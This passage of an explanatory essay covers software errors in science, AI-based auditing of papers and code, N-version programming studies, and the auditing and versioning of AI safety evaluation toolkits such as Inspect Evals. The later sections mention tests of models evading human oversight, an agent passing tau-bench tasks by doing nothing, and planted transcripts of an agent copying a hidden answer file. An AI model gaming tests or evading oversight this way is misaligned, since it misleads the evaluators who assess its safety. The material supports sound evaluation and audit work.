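According to the announcement, the project had indexed about 150,000 papers and "audited 50,000 for issues". Durrett said that the 50,000 went through a shallow screen for problems such as plagiarism, retractions and leftover chatbot text, and that it found very little. The model checked only 659 papers in detail, the 200 most cited and 459 that the project added later. All 872 errors come from this group, an average of 1.3 per paper. Astrophysics papers could contain that many major errors, but the rate could also be this high if the model counts debatable sentences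 as major errors.

Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, looked at a few items on papers he knew. The first on the list concerns a 2015 paper on how the chemical make-up of galaxies depends on their mass. The AI's objection was that the paper's simulations matched observations only if one used different calibration methods for different cosmic epochs. Torrey thought the claim of a match was perhaps generous, but that the evidence supported it and it was not an error. He added that the AI's corrected version relied too much on one calibration, when astronomers generally avoid depending on a single one. Torrey had no obvious motive to protect the paper, since he had co-written one of the studies that criticise its claim.

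The fourth item is easier to test. The AI said that a 2018 method for simulating supernovae does not conserve momentum exactly, although the paper says it does. A researcher could check this by running the method and comparing the total momentum before and after an explosion.

Torrey's check shows that the label "major error" is unreliable, and Durrett is right that "audited" overstated what happened to most of the papers. But a few items on familiar papers can't show how many of the 872 are wrong, so the published checks don't support his statement that "a lot" of them are AI errors. A random sample would give a better estimate. If specialists checked 100 random items and upheld 60, the true share of valid items would probably be between 50 and 70 per cent.

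Researchers have measured this for papers about AI. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker built on GPT-5 that looks only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or claims that contradict the reported results. Human experts examined 316 of its reports and upheld 83.2 per cent. That rate may not hold for astrophysics, because the checker's developers excluded matters of judgement, and the first item on Handmer's list is largely a matter of judgement.

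Mathematicians can use a firmer test, the counterexample, which is a particular case in which a theorem fails. A reader can check it without trusting the model that found it. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), by Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich, describes a study in which GPT-6.1 Sol searched 656 papers for counterexamples to their main theorems. After verification and grading by severity, 64 per cent of the papers had at least one counterexample, but only 6 per cent had a major error that required reworking a central claim. The other papers with counterexamples had gaps in their literal wording or mistakes that were simple to repair.

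### How often AI reports about code are right

In software, the equivalent of a counterexample is an input that produces a demonstrably wrong output. A crash is one kind of oracle, an automatic signal that something has gone wrong, but most faults in the earlier cases produced ordinary-looking numbers. Many were logic bugs, in which a program runs normally but breaks an implicit rule about how it should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest methods worked best.

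One way to find bugs that give no signal is to write down the rule the code should follow and test it. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had Claude read a function and its documentation, propose a property that should hold for every input, and run a program that searched for an input that violated it. Claude's test found that a function in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, sometimes returned negative numbers when drawing from a distribution that has only positive values.

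Claude wrote 984 reports on more than 100 Python packages. The researchers selected 50 for review and judged 56 per cent valid, but only 32 per cent both valid and worth sending to the maintainers. They then had Claude score all the reports against a rubric. Of the highest-scoring reports, 86 per cent were valid and 81 per cent were both valid and worth sending.

*scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes a tool that checks scientific Python code for 66 known mistakes, such as letting test data influence how researchers prepare the training data. A large AI model writes questions about these mistakes, and a small model on the user's own computer then answers them for each file. On short examples written to test the tool, 97.7 per cent of its answers were right. It did much worse on real code. On notebooks that people had labelled, it found every case of the test-data mistake, but 35 per cent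 of its reports were false alarms. It never detected a related mistake, overlap between the training and test data.

Samsonau also ran the tool on code from published papers and used a larger AI model to judge its reports. The larger model judged 62 per cent of the reports correct for the papers he had used to refine the questions and 54 per cent for a separate set. Reports of "critical" problems in the first set were the least reliable, with only 5 of 21 judged correct. Because the tool uses a small model, these figures are limited evidence about stronger AI models, but they do show that a score on short test examples predicts little about performance on published code.

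*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these tests, examined whether AI models would find the bugs that maintainers consider worth fixing. The researchers took 20 software projects as they stood on 1 January 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They gave the old code to ten AI models. Models that had to search a whole project at once found less than 1 per cent of the bugs. When the researchers divided the files into small groups, the best run found 20.8 per cent.

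At most 8.1 per cent of any model's reports matched a bug that the maintainers had fixed. The other reports could still be right, because many real bugs were unfixed when the period ended. For a sample of reports, a panel of AI models tried to demonstrate each bug on realistic input, and it confirmed 84 per cent of those that matched no fix. The researchers graded 180 reports by hand and agreed with the panel on 93 per cent of those that both could decide.

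| Test | Reports judged | Judged correct | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maaz and colleagues, Python packages | 50 | 56% | The researchers |
| Samsonau, separate set of papers' code | 74 | 54% | An AI model |
| Paina and colleagues, 20 software projects | 900 | 85% | AI models, with human checks |
| *To Err Is Human*, AI papers | 316 | 83% | Human experts |

The table cannot be used to rank the tools because the AI models and the definitions of a correct report differ too much between tests. Even within Paina and colleagues' test, the share of valid reports varied by model. Of the nine models checked for this, three had a share of 64 to 73 per cent, and most of the others had 89 to 95 per cent.

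The models also found a different mix of bugs from the one the maintainers fixed. Local errors, such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons, made up 19 per cent of the models' reports but 10 per cent of the maintainers' fixes. Missing code for a supported kind of input made up 8 per cent of the reports and 18 per cent of the fixes. Paina and colleagues suggest that people tend to notice visible failures, while AI models more often find errors that make results subtly wrong. If so, this difference could be an advantage in scientific software, where subtly wrong results do the most harm.

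An AI audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a program is sound, because even the best run missed about four in five of the bugs that maintainers went on to fix. AI models did much better in *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026), which measured how often they detect errors in policy research. The best models found about 30 per cent of errors in early 2025, and in July 2026 one found 99 per cent on a set of cases with a single error each. That result concerns research papers and a fixed list of error types, so it doesn't show that a model would find 99 per cent of the bugs in a large program.

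Checking the reports can cost far more than producing them. The run that found 20.8 per cent of the bugs cost $1,185 and produced 8,285 reports. Maaz and colleagues sent their high-priority reports to three experts, who spent an average of one hour on each bug. At that rate, checking 8,285 reports would take about four years of full-time work.

### What an AI report needs before it counts as a fault

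The cases suggest five requirements.

1. The report should identify the faulty code and the versions that contain it. A reader can't otherwise tell whether a published analysis ran through it.
2. It should include an input that gives a wrong output, so that other people can reproduce the problem.
3. There should be evidence of what the program is meant to do. Claude reported that a function in the date library python-dateutil put Easter on days other than Sunday in some years. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function was using a different calendar.
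4. Somebody should measure the effect on the kinds of data that people actually analyse. The DESeq2 error would look harmless to anyone who tested it only on bulk samples.
5. A person who understands the method should confirm the finding. Agreement from a second AI model is weaker evidence, because the models in Paina and colleagues' test tended to report the same types of bugs, and it would be weaker still for a toolkit that tests AI models.

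The likelihood-ratio error in DESeq2 comes close to meeting these requirements. In its review, Claude names a version, measures the effect and compares the code with the documentation. A maintainer or another statistician could settle the matter by rerunning the simulation with the faulty code and with a corrected version. The first astrophysics item is much further from being established as an error, because Torrey disputes that the paper's claim was wrong.

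Claude found a real bug that made NumPy wrongly return negative numbers, but its proposed fix was wrong. Maaz and colleagues traced the problem to a calculation that lost almost all its precision for some inputs. They wrote a more stable formula, which the maintainers tested and added to the library.

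## What the cases share and where they differ

Claude found the DESeq2 error by reading the program's code. None of the other faults in the table is known to have been discovered that way.

| Case | Type of fault | Years undetected | How it came to light | Affected papers | Known change in results | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang's protein structures | Coding error, private program | 5 | Another laboratory's structure disagreed | 5 | Structures wrong | Retractions |
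| fMRI clusters | False assumption about noise | Unknown | Null data | 2,500–3,500 (estimates) | Unknown for most papers | New methods in the programs |
| AFNI's 3dClustSim | Coding error | 15 | Null data, then reading the code | Unknown | False-positive rates 1–5 points too high | Silent fix |
| GingerALE | Coding errors | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Threshold too lenient in at least one paper | New version, technical report, a corrigendum |
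| Gene names in Excel | Unsuitable default | Unknown | Genes came back as "unknown" | 3,436 in the larger scan | No conclusion known to have changed | New gene names, optional setting |
| Air pollution (S-PLUS) | Unsuitable default | About 5 | Another method gave other answers | About 40 rechecked, total unknown | National estimate a third lower | Joint reanalysis, tighter default |
| NMR script | Coding error | 5 | Another computer gave another answer | Unknown (158 cite the protocol) | No published structure known to be wrong | New script, addendum |
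| msprime example | Error in copied code | Unknown | Second implementation | Unknown | Unknown | Corrected model in a shared catalogue |
| Gravitational waves | Wrong formula in five programs | About 9 | Unknown | Number unknown | Error margins too narrow | Reweighting, reruns, status list |
| ROUGE packages | Coding errors, differing defaults | Unknown | Comparison with the original program | Over 2,000 (estimate) | Unknown | None coordinated |
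| METR's time horizons | Coding error | At most about 1 | Unknown | Unknown | Recent horizons up to 20% lower | Dated notice, new figures |
| DESeq2's likelihood-ratio test | Coding error | Unknown | An AI model read the code | Unknown | False-positive rate 6.1% instead of 4.4% in a simulation | Unknown |

Records exist of how nine of the twelve faults were discovered. In eight of those cases, somebody compared the program's output with something else, such as null data, a second program's output or a rival laboratory's result.

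Users rarely noticed the bugs because the wrong output was usually a plausible number and they had nothing to compare it with. When most of a field uses the same program, its errors also shape what researchers expect to see. A correct result can then look wrong, as scientists whose results contradicted Chang's structures found when they tried to publish.

For most of the cases, nobody knows whether the main conclusions still hold. Researchers have rechecked the central results in four. Chang's structures were wrong. The other three rechecks still found that particles raised daily deaths, that gravitational waves agreed with general relativity, and that AI time horizons were growing fast, though some of the estimates became smaller or less certain. These three offer limited reassurance because their data were still available and most of the people who rechecked the results had originally published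 them.

The fMRI programs produced false findings, while spreadsheets lost real ones. The effort spent on correction was not proportional to the number of affected papers. METR recalculated every figure after a small error, but nobody has organised a recheck of the ROUGE papers. The most thorough corrections came where one organisation had access to the data and a reason to act.

### Why the table gives no base rate

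These cases are known because somebody looked and published what they found. The table therefore can't show what share of programs contain a serious fault, or how often such faults change results. The column of years is also biased, because an error that enters a program in 2010 and isn't found until 2040 can't be in the table yet. Faults probably last longer than these figures suggest.

Hatton (1997), in *The T-Experiments*, came closer to a base rate by starting from programs instead of known errors. He ran automatic checkers over 55 Fortran packages and 68 C packages in regular use, about five million lines, to find misuses of the language, such as reading a variable before giving it a value. He reports about 12 serious faults per 1,000 executable lines of Fortran and 8 per 1,000 of C, although the figures in his table work out to only about 5 for C. These rates are close to the 10 per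 1,000 that Soergel assumed for a typical bioinformatics analysis. But the faults are places where a program could go wrong, and the code came from owners who chose to submit it, so the rates do not show what share of papers are wrong.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

People naturally trust a result when two programs agree on it. Engineers have built safety systems on the same idea. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program for the same task, and a voting system takes the majority answer. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, both will fail at once in only one run in a million.

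Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not remove the same mistakes from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

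Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of the inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). In one pair, a Virginia program failed 323 times and an Irvine program 936 times. By chance they should have failed together less than once, but the Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs that the Virginia program failed on.

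About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that different people make mistakes in the same places.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the study, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The study was limited because most of the programmers had little professional experience and they all solved the same small problem. According to the original paper, however, the program written by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

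In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The agents wrote 69 programs in three languages, and 48 passed the 200 tests.

| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program, per million inputs | 9,656 | 10,469 |
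| Shared failures expected if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Shared failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |

The agents' most common mistake was in testing whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. This mistake appeared in programs in all three languages.

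Agreement among programs still has some value. Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every group of three programs, which cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. About 68 per cent of the groups never failed. The rest averaged about 416 failures per million, and none had more than 419. Voting removed most of the errors that only one program made but left those that many programs shared.

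### Nine seismic packages

Hatton's second experiment compared working scientific software. Companies that search for oil and gas process seismic recordings through a long series of calculations. Because they compete, they had written their packages separately, though often from the same published formulas. Between 1990 and 1994, Hatton and Andy Roberts of Enterprise Oil had the same data processed with nine packages, following a 46-page document that fixed the order of the steps and every setting. They compared the output after each of 14 steps that used published formulas.

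| Comparison | Significant figures that agreed |
|---|---|
| Nine packages, after reading in the data | 6 |
| One package on different computers | 4 |
| Nine packages, at the end | 1 |

Geologists relied on two or three significant figures for some of their conclusions, and Hatton warns that the differences could have put a 20-million-dollar well in the wrong place. The second row, from an earlier study, suggests that the computers explain little of the disagreement. Several times, the researchers reported a discrepancy to a package's developers. Each time, the developers found a fault, and fixing it removed the discrepancy.

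Different packages were furthest from the rest at different steps, so a user could not have solved the problem by picking the best one. Hatton and Roberts, in *How accurate is scientific software* (1994), estimated that the disagreement grew by about 1 per cent per 4,000 lines of code. The figures are too old to indicate the accuracy of today's packages, but they show how much error a comparison can uncover in software that companies had tested and used daily.

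If two programs give clearly different answers to the same precisely defined calculation, at least one of them is wrong. Researchers usually learn more from such a disagreement than from agreement, because two programs that agree may both be wrong.

### What a second program must do differently

A second program is a useful check only if it is unlikely to repeat the first one's mistake, and how it needs to differ from the first depends on the mistake.

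- An independent reimplementation can catch a slip in turning a paper into code, as it did with the msprime example.
- If the answer might depend on the computer, the same program on a different machine will do, as with the NMR script.
- An unsuitable default calls for different settings or a method that doesn't need the setting, such as the conventional regression in the air-pollution studies.
- A wrong formula or a false assumption is the hardest to catch, because the second program may share it, as the gravitational-wave programs did. Here the check has to avoid the formula altogether, for instance by using simulated data with a known answer.

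Superficial differences between programs do little to make their failures independent. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve AI models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. Majority votes among five programs raised average reliability from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24 per cent of the possible gain. Changing the language helped less than changing the model, and changing the prompt hardly helped at all. The programs' failures also coincided more on extreme inputs, such as the largest values allowed, where a user most needs an independent check.

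Knight and Leveson suggested borrowing a practice from hardware engineers, who work out which failures two designs might share and then change one design to prevent them. For scientific software, this means identifying the assumption that would do the most damage if it were false and choosing a second method that doesn't rely on it.

### When an update changes the answer

Two versions of the same program can also give different results. Ershova and Schneider, writing as editors of the journal *European Union Politics*, describe on the LSE Impact Blog how they tried to reproduce the results of an article they had conditionally accepted. Their numbers differed from the author's. After a long exchange, they and the author traced the difference to a commercial statistics package, whose maker had changed the algorithm behind one estimator.

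The company reported the change but did not say which version was more accurate. The new algorithm could have corrected an error, or it could have been faster but less accurate. The editors want authors to report the version they used and, if possible, the date of their last update. They also recommend repeating an analysis in other software when the estimator is fairly new. But they don't name the package or the estimator, so other users can't tell from the account whether their own results are affected.

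If a paper reported the software version, readers would know which answer to expect, though not which answer is right. Many papers omit it. Howison and Bullard examined 90 biology articles from 2000 to 2010 and found that 28 per cent of software mentions gave a version. Du, Cohoon and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding progress in software citation*, checked 210 mentions by hand, mostly from papers on COVID-19, and found a version in 46 per cent. Among all 295,609 mentions their program had extracted, the share was 35 per cent. Practice varies between fields. In *Computationally reproducing results from meta-analyses in ecology and evolutionary biology*, 66 per cent of 144 mentions gave a version, not counting the R programming language and its add-ons.

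These percentages describe mentions, so they leave out software that was used but not named. *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* (Mockus, 2026) reports that only 65 per cent of the articles Howison and Bullard studied mentioned any software. The share of analyses with a known software version must therefore be lower than the share of mentions that give one.

A formal citation doesn't necessarily identify the version of the software used. Du and colleagues found a version in 35 per cent of formal citations and 48 per cent of informal mentions, though the sample contained too few formal citations to be sure of the difference. One likely reason formal citations omit the version is that authors usually cite an article about the program, and the article stays the same when the program changes. *Best practices in software citation* (Van-Lane, Broekgaarden and colleagues, 2026) recommends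 citing the exact version of the software itself, because different versions can produce different results.

Sometimes a new version of a program even tests a different hypothesis. *Which software packages did researchers use to meta-analyze fMRI data?* found that researchers were still using old versions of SDM-PSI, a program for pooling brain-imaging studies, alongside version 6. The old versions test whether the reported locations cluster around a point in the brain, while version 6 tests whether there is an effect at that point. If a paper names SDM-PSI without the version, a reader may not know which test it used.

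## Auditing and versioning shared AI safety toolkits

Researchers who test AI models for dangerous abilities also get different results from different versions of their software. Many of them use Inspect, a free framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and Inspect Evals, a collection of more than 200 ready-made tests for it. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found faults in such toolkits that changed some scores by tens of percentage points, usually without an error message. A planned audit can catch many of these faults. Since February 2026, Inspect Evals has given each test a version number that shows when two scores are no longer comparable.

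### What a safety toolkit contains

The tests in Inspect Evals measure, among other things, whether AI models help with cybercrime, whether they can get round human oversight and how much they know about biological weapons. Arcadia Impact, the non-profit that maintained the tests in 2025, says in its funding appeal *Inspect Evals* that AISI, its US counterpart CAISI, and METR all use them. CAISI also based its version of a cybersecurity test on the copy in Inspect Evals, so an error in that copy could affect two governments' results.

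The guide to Inspect from UK AISI divides a test into a dataset of tasks, a solver that runs the model and a scorer. A full toolkit has a few more parts:

| Part | What it does | How a fault would enter the results |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Supply the requests, files and correct answers | A leaked answer makes a weak model look capable |
| Running code | Sends prompts to the model and operates its tools | A broken tool makes a dangerous model look harmless |
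| Scorer | Marks each attempt by a fixed rule | A rule that misreads refusals counts them as compliance |
| Judge model | Marks answers that no simple rule can | It flags harmless behaviour or misses bad behaviour |
| Logs | Record every message and action | A wrong record misleads anyone who checks the score |
| Analysis code | Turns the marks into rates and margins of error | The figures for every model can shift |

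Bugs that lower scores are especially risky in tests of dangerous abilities, because they can make people think a model is safe to release. On an ordinary leaderboard, such a bug only moves the developer down a few places.

### Leaked answers and skipped grading

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is a shared toolkit and public ranking for AI agents, which are AI models that act through software tools. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes 21,730 runs of nine models on nine tests. In one test, tau-bench airline, an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer. The team used an agent from the test's official code, which shows the model a few worked examples before it starts. After spending about $1,000 on these runs, the team used an AI program to read the logs and found that the examples included items from the test itself. The team discarded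 every result from that agent.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, applied a checklist to ten popular agent tests. Seven had faulty scoring, and seven had faulty tasks. On tau-bench airline, an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38 per cent of the tasks, while one built on GPT-4o passed 35 per cent. In some tasks, the simulated customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and an agent passes by doing nothing.

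The leaderboard had other faults. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) recomputed some of the leaderboard's results from the saved logs. On 41 airline tasks, a general-purpose agent had scored 13 percentage points below an agent written for the test. Tau-bench grades an attempt only when the conversation formally ends, and the general-purpose agent often stopped in a way that did not count as a formal ending. The toolkit had graded 51 per cent of its attempts, compared with 98 per cent of the other agent's, and recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded all the attempts, the general-purpose agent's score rose from 30 to 43 per cent and the gap closed.

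Most of that gain came from tasks an agent passes by leaving the bookings unchanged, which is close to the weakness Zhu and colleagues had criticised. On tasks that required a change, the score rose only from 28 to 33 per cent. The new tie shows that the toolkit had treated the two agents unequally, but is weak evidence that they are equally good.

Liu also found that the toolkit had exactly doubled the reported cost of 70 of 134 runs. In 68 per cent of 2,334 saved airline records, it had listed the grading program's actions as the agent's own. In 58 of those records, the agent had used no tools, but the record contained the complete correct sequence of actions. Anyone who searched such records for dangerous actions could blame the agent for something the grader did. The maintainers confirmed all three faults.

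### Faults in safety tests

One scoring program in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) identified the model's answer to a multiple-choice question by searching for a standalone capital letter, which also matched the word "I". The resulting errors of 32 to 41 percentage points were large enough to distort the ranking of the frameworks under test. The researchers found the bug by reading the raw answers. Repeating their analysis under many alternative choices had not exposed it. Their main scoring program was unaffected because it accepted only letters among the options.

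*HealthCraft* (2026) describes a safety test in simulated emergency medicine whose developers fixed six bugs after circulating results. When they rescored the old transcripts with the repaired program, 611 verdicts on individual criteria changed, 602 from "satisfied" to "unsatisfied", so the old scorer had been too lenient. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (2026) reports the opposite effect in a robot safety leaderboard, where a scoring revision penalised the more capable systems by raising the measured safety cost when a robot completed its task.

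UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists two scoring faults in Inspect that were repaired in October. In the first, two scorers gave a perfect mark whenever standardising the correct answer's text left it empty. In the second, a blank option in a multiple-choice question could shift the letters of the other options. The entries give no estimate of how many results these faults changed.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports an automated inspection of 34,285 tasks from 168 tests. The inspection flagged major problems in 25.7 per cent of all tasks, 13.2 per cent of mathematics tasks and 42.2 per cent of safety and alignment tasks. These shares may be too high, because AI auditors raise many false alarms about code. The difference between fields could come partly from safety tasks with debatable answers, which an auditor can easily mistake for wrong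 ones.

### Known-answer tests

An audit can start with checks that need few or no calls to an AI model. The auditor runs the scorer on a correct solution, a wrong answer to every question, and an agent that does nothing, then checks whether each gets the expected score. Running the do-nothing agent would have revealed the problem in tau-bench before anyone used the benchmark to rank models.

Tools that examine the inside of a model are harder to check against known answers. Sparse autoencoders, for example, split a network's internal activity into separate features, but nobody knows the true features of a real language model. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) therefore tested SAEBench, the standard toolkit for scoring these autoencoders, on artificial data with 16,384 known features. The test included 35 trained autoencoders, plus one perfect autoencoder and three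 deliberately spoiled ones.

At some settings, one of SAEBench's measures tended to give better autoencoders lower scores. Scores on another fell as autoencoders for a real language model received more training. That measure was also so noisy that, at one setting where its average score was 0.094, two single runs had to differ by 0.083 before the difference was reliable. Chanin advises against using either measure.

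### Harmless transcripts and false alarms

The next step is to measure how often a judge model raises a false alarm. Transcripts that people have read and found harmless can serve as null data, as resting-brain scans did in the fMRI tests.

In an invented example, a judge flags 35 of 500 harmless transcripts. Its false-positive rate is 7 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 5 to 10 per cent. The team then tests a new AI model in 20 independent scenarios and plans to call it unsafe if the judge flags any of them. If the model behaves perfectly, the chance of at least one false alarm is

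1 − 0.93²⁰ = 0.77

or 77 per cent. With a false-positive rate of 5 per cent the chance would be 64 per cent, and with 10 per cent it would be 88 per cent.

To bring the chance of a false alarm across 20 scenarios down to 5 per cent, the judge could flag no more than about 1 in 390 harmless transcripts. A sample of 500 is too small to show that its rate is this low. Even if the judge flagged none of them, its true rate could be 0.6 per cent, which gives an 11 per cent chance of a false alarm. If the scenarios resemble one another, false alarms will tend to cluster.

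A high false-positive rate does less damage if a person reads every flagged transcript before the team reports a result. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) used a deliberately oversensitive detector for leaked answers. It produced 348 hits on seven tasks, and human readers found no real leaks among them. One trigger was the phrase "ground truth", which the agents had used for test cases they invented.

The harmless transcripts should resemble the ones in the real test. A judge that passes 500 conversations about cooking may still flag a model that explains why it won't help build a weapon.

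### Planted bad behaviour

An auditor has to measure the cases a judge misses as well as its false positives, because a judge that never flags anything has no false positives. Kapoor and colleagues checked flags from their log reader by hand and upheld 87 to 100 per cent of them in three samples. They did not measure missed cases, which are hard to find in long transcripts. An auditor can avoid having to search for them by planting bad behaviour in known places, for instance by writing transcripts in which an agent copies a hidden answer file.

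Suppose the judge in the invented example catches 80 of 100 planted cases, and 1 in 100 transcripts from the real test contains bad behaviour. Among 1,000 transcripts, it will flag about 8 of the 10 bad ones and 69 of the 990 harmless ones, so only about one flag in ten will be correct. The 80 per cent probably overstates the share of real misconduct the judge would catch, because planted misconduct is often more obvious.

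### A second platform and a second program

The auditor then runs the same test on a different kind of processor. TransformerLens, a widely used library for studying how language models work internally, relies on the general-purpose library PyTorch. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) reports a standard exercise in which GPT-2 must complete a sentence with the right name. On an ordinary processor, the right name scored 3.36 higher than the wrong one and had a probability of 67.7 per cent. On an Apple graphics chip, it scored 0.99 lower and had a probability of 0.0 per cent. The program gave no warning. The researchers reran all eight of their experiments on an ordinary processor and got consistent results.

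For models that run on someone else's computers, the equivalent is a second provider. Kapoor and colleagues note that OpenRouter, which passes requests to various providers, could by default answer successive calls with differently compressed copies of the same model.

An independent reimplementation takes more work. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how Inspect Evals compares its versions of published tests with the originals. Contributors run leading models and investigate any result that differs from the reference by more than 5 per cent. They often use only a sample of the questions to save money. If the limit means percentage points, a perfect copy of a test with scores near 50 per cent would exceed it by chance about a third of the time on a sample of 100 questions. Matching totals can also hide errors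 that cancel out, so it is better to compare the marks on each question, as Grusky did with ROUGE. Contributors who work from the original code may also copy its bugs, and Abbas and colleagues found buggy reference programs.

### Reading the logs

Reading logs can expose faults that nobody thought to test for. Agent tests depend on many pieces of software, and *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* explains that AISI increasingly reads transcripts as well as counting passes, partly because a bug can make a task impossible to solve. The workflow in Inspect Evals' *AGENTS.md* uses AI models to look for failures with external causes, correct answers in the wrong format, passes achieved by a trick, and refusals. It recommends scanning at least 100 attempts. A full reading comes last because it is laborious, but it is worth reading a few transcripts from a trial run before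 the team pays for the rest.

Audits need checking too. The first version of Liu's audit overlooked 73 attempts that the toolkit had graded, and Liu published a correction. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) records five types of failure, including a scorer that cut text short, that its researchers ran into while auditing five safety tests.

### Who could do the audits and pay for them

The maintainers know the code best, but they would be checking their own work, and they have had little time to do it. In 2025 Arcadia Impact asked AISI to fund the equivalent of three full-time staff and got funding for 1.2. Private donors then gave the $50,000 it requested to cover the gap. Staff at AISI and CAISI had told the maintainers about silent failures, and users were running their own quality checks because they did not trust the tests, so several teams were checking the same code.

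One shared audit would probably cost these institutes less than separate ones. They could hire outside evaluators, for whom NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI institutes, has written guidance on running existing tests. AISI should not do the audit itself, because it publishes Inspect and has funded Inspect Evals. AI companies use scores from these tools to show that their models are safe, so they could help fund the audit but should not choose the auditor.

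Some parts of auditing take little time or money. Liu examined two leaderboards in a few days without running an agent. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports a cost of under $15 for having five AI models audit 50 complex tasks, though experts still have to review the findings.

### How Inspect Evals numbers its tasks

Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* policy gives every task a version such as 3-D. The number increases when a change could make new scores incomparable with old ones, and the letter advances when a change could break the commands people use to run the task.

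| Change to a task at version 3-D | New version |
|---|---|
| Bug fix that affects results | 4-D |
| New scoring rule, data or prompt | 4-D |
| Setting renamed from `max_toks` to `max_tokens` | 3-E |
| New option to shuffle the questions | 3-E |
| New scoring rule and a renamed setting | 4-E |

Neither the number nor the letter in a test's version ever goes back, and new tests start at 1-A. If a test consists of several tasks, their versions rise together. Whoever raises a version must describe the change in the test's changelog. Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* requires the new version in the package's changelog as well. One of the policy's sample entries, for version 2-B of a test called StrongREJECT, records a fix to how the program picks its judge model.

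### MLE-Bench from 3-A to 4-B

MLE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can do machine-learning work, using old competitions from the website Kaggle. Version 3-A, of 19 February 2026, skipped a competition that was no longer available. A week later, version 4-B raised a time limit to six minutes and let users set the computer's memory and processing power. The version number went from 3 to 4 because the longer limit could raise scores, and the letter went from A to B because the new settings changed how people run the task.

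Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* gives example results for GPT-4o on both versions:

| Share of competitions | Version 3-A | Version 4-B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid entry | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Better than the median entry | 45.5% | 59.1% |
| Any medal | 18.2% | 31.8% |

The guide attributes the higher scores to the extra time, but the percentages are based on only 22 competitions. The rise amounts to medals in three more competitions, about one standard error of the difference, so chance could also explain it.

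The log of each run stores N as `task_version` and the whole label as `full_task_version`. A reader who finds 3 in one log and 4 in another knows that the scores may not be comparable. To rerun version 3-A, a researcher can install an older release of the package that contains it. If there is none, the procedure is:

1. Find the change that introduced 4-B, using the changelog or the history of the code.
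2. Install Inspect Evals from the state of the code just before that change.
3. Print the task's version to confirm that it is 3-A.
4. Run the test.

Someone who has tested an old model on version 3-A of an evaluation and a new model on version 4-B can compare them by rerunning the old model on 4-B or testing the new one on 3-A. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* recommends these two options and warns that both can be expensive.

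Rescoring the saved transcripts takes less computation than rerunning the test, but it helps only if the change affects scoring alone. Rescoring can also introduce errors. Liu rescored four files from tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench, with the test's own command. The program misidentified the type of agent and rebuilt the simulation without the customer's tools. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points, and the program still printed them as ordinary results.

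### What the version number misses

N rises only if somebody realises that a change affects results. If the maintainers underestimate the effect of a fix, as the AFNI team arguably did when it listed one as minor, N stays the same. An unnoticed bug doesn't raise N either, so two scores with the same N can be comparable and both wrong. A rise in N also doesn't show whether the old scores were wrong, because a longer time limit and the repair of a serious scoring bug each add one.

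The version number also covers only the task, while a score depends on the underlying software too. According to UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the 23 November release works with Inspect 0.3.285 or later, but the fix for blank options came in 0.3.287. Two teams could therefore run the same task version from the same release, one with the fix and one without it. An earlier Inspect update changed the order of text and images in some prompts, and UK AISI warned that baselines "may shift on rerun". N would be the same despite such differences, but a careful reader can spot them in the logs, which record the versions of both packages.

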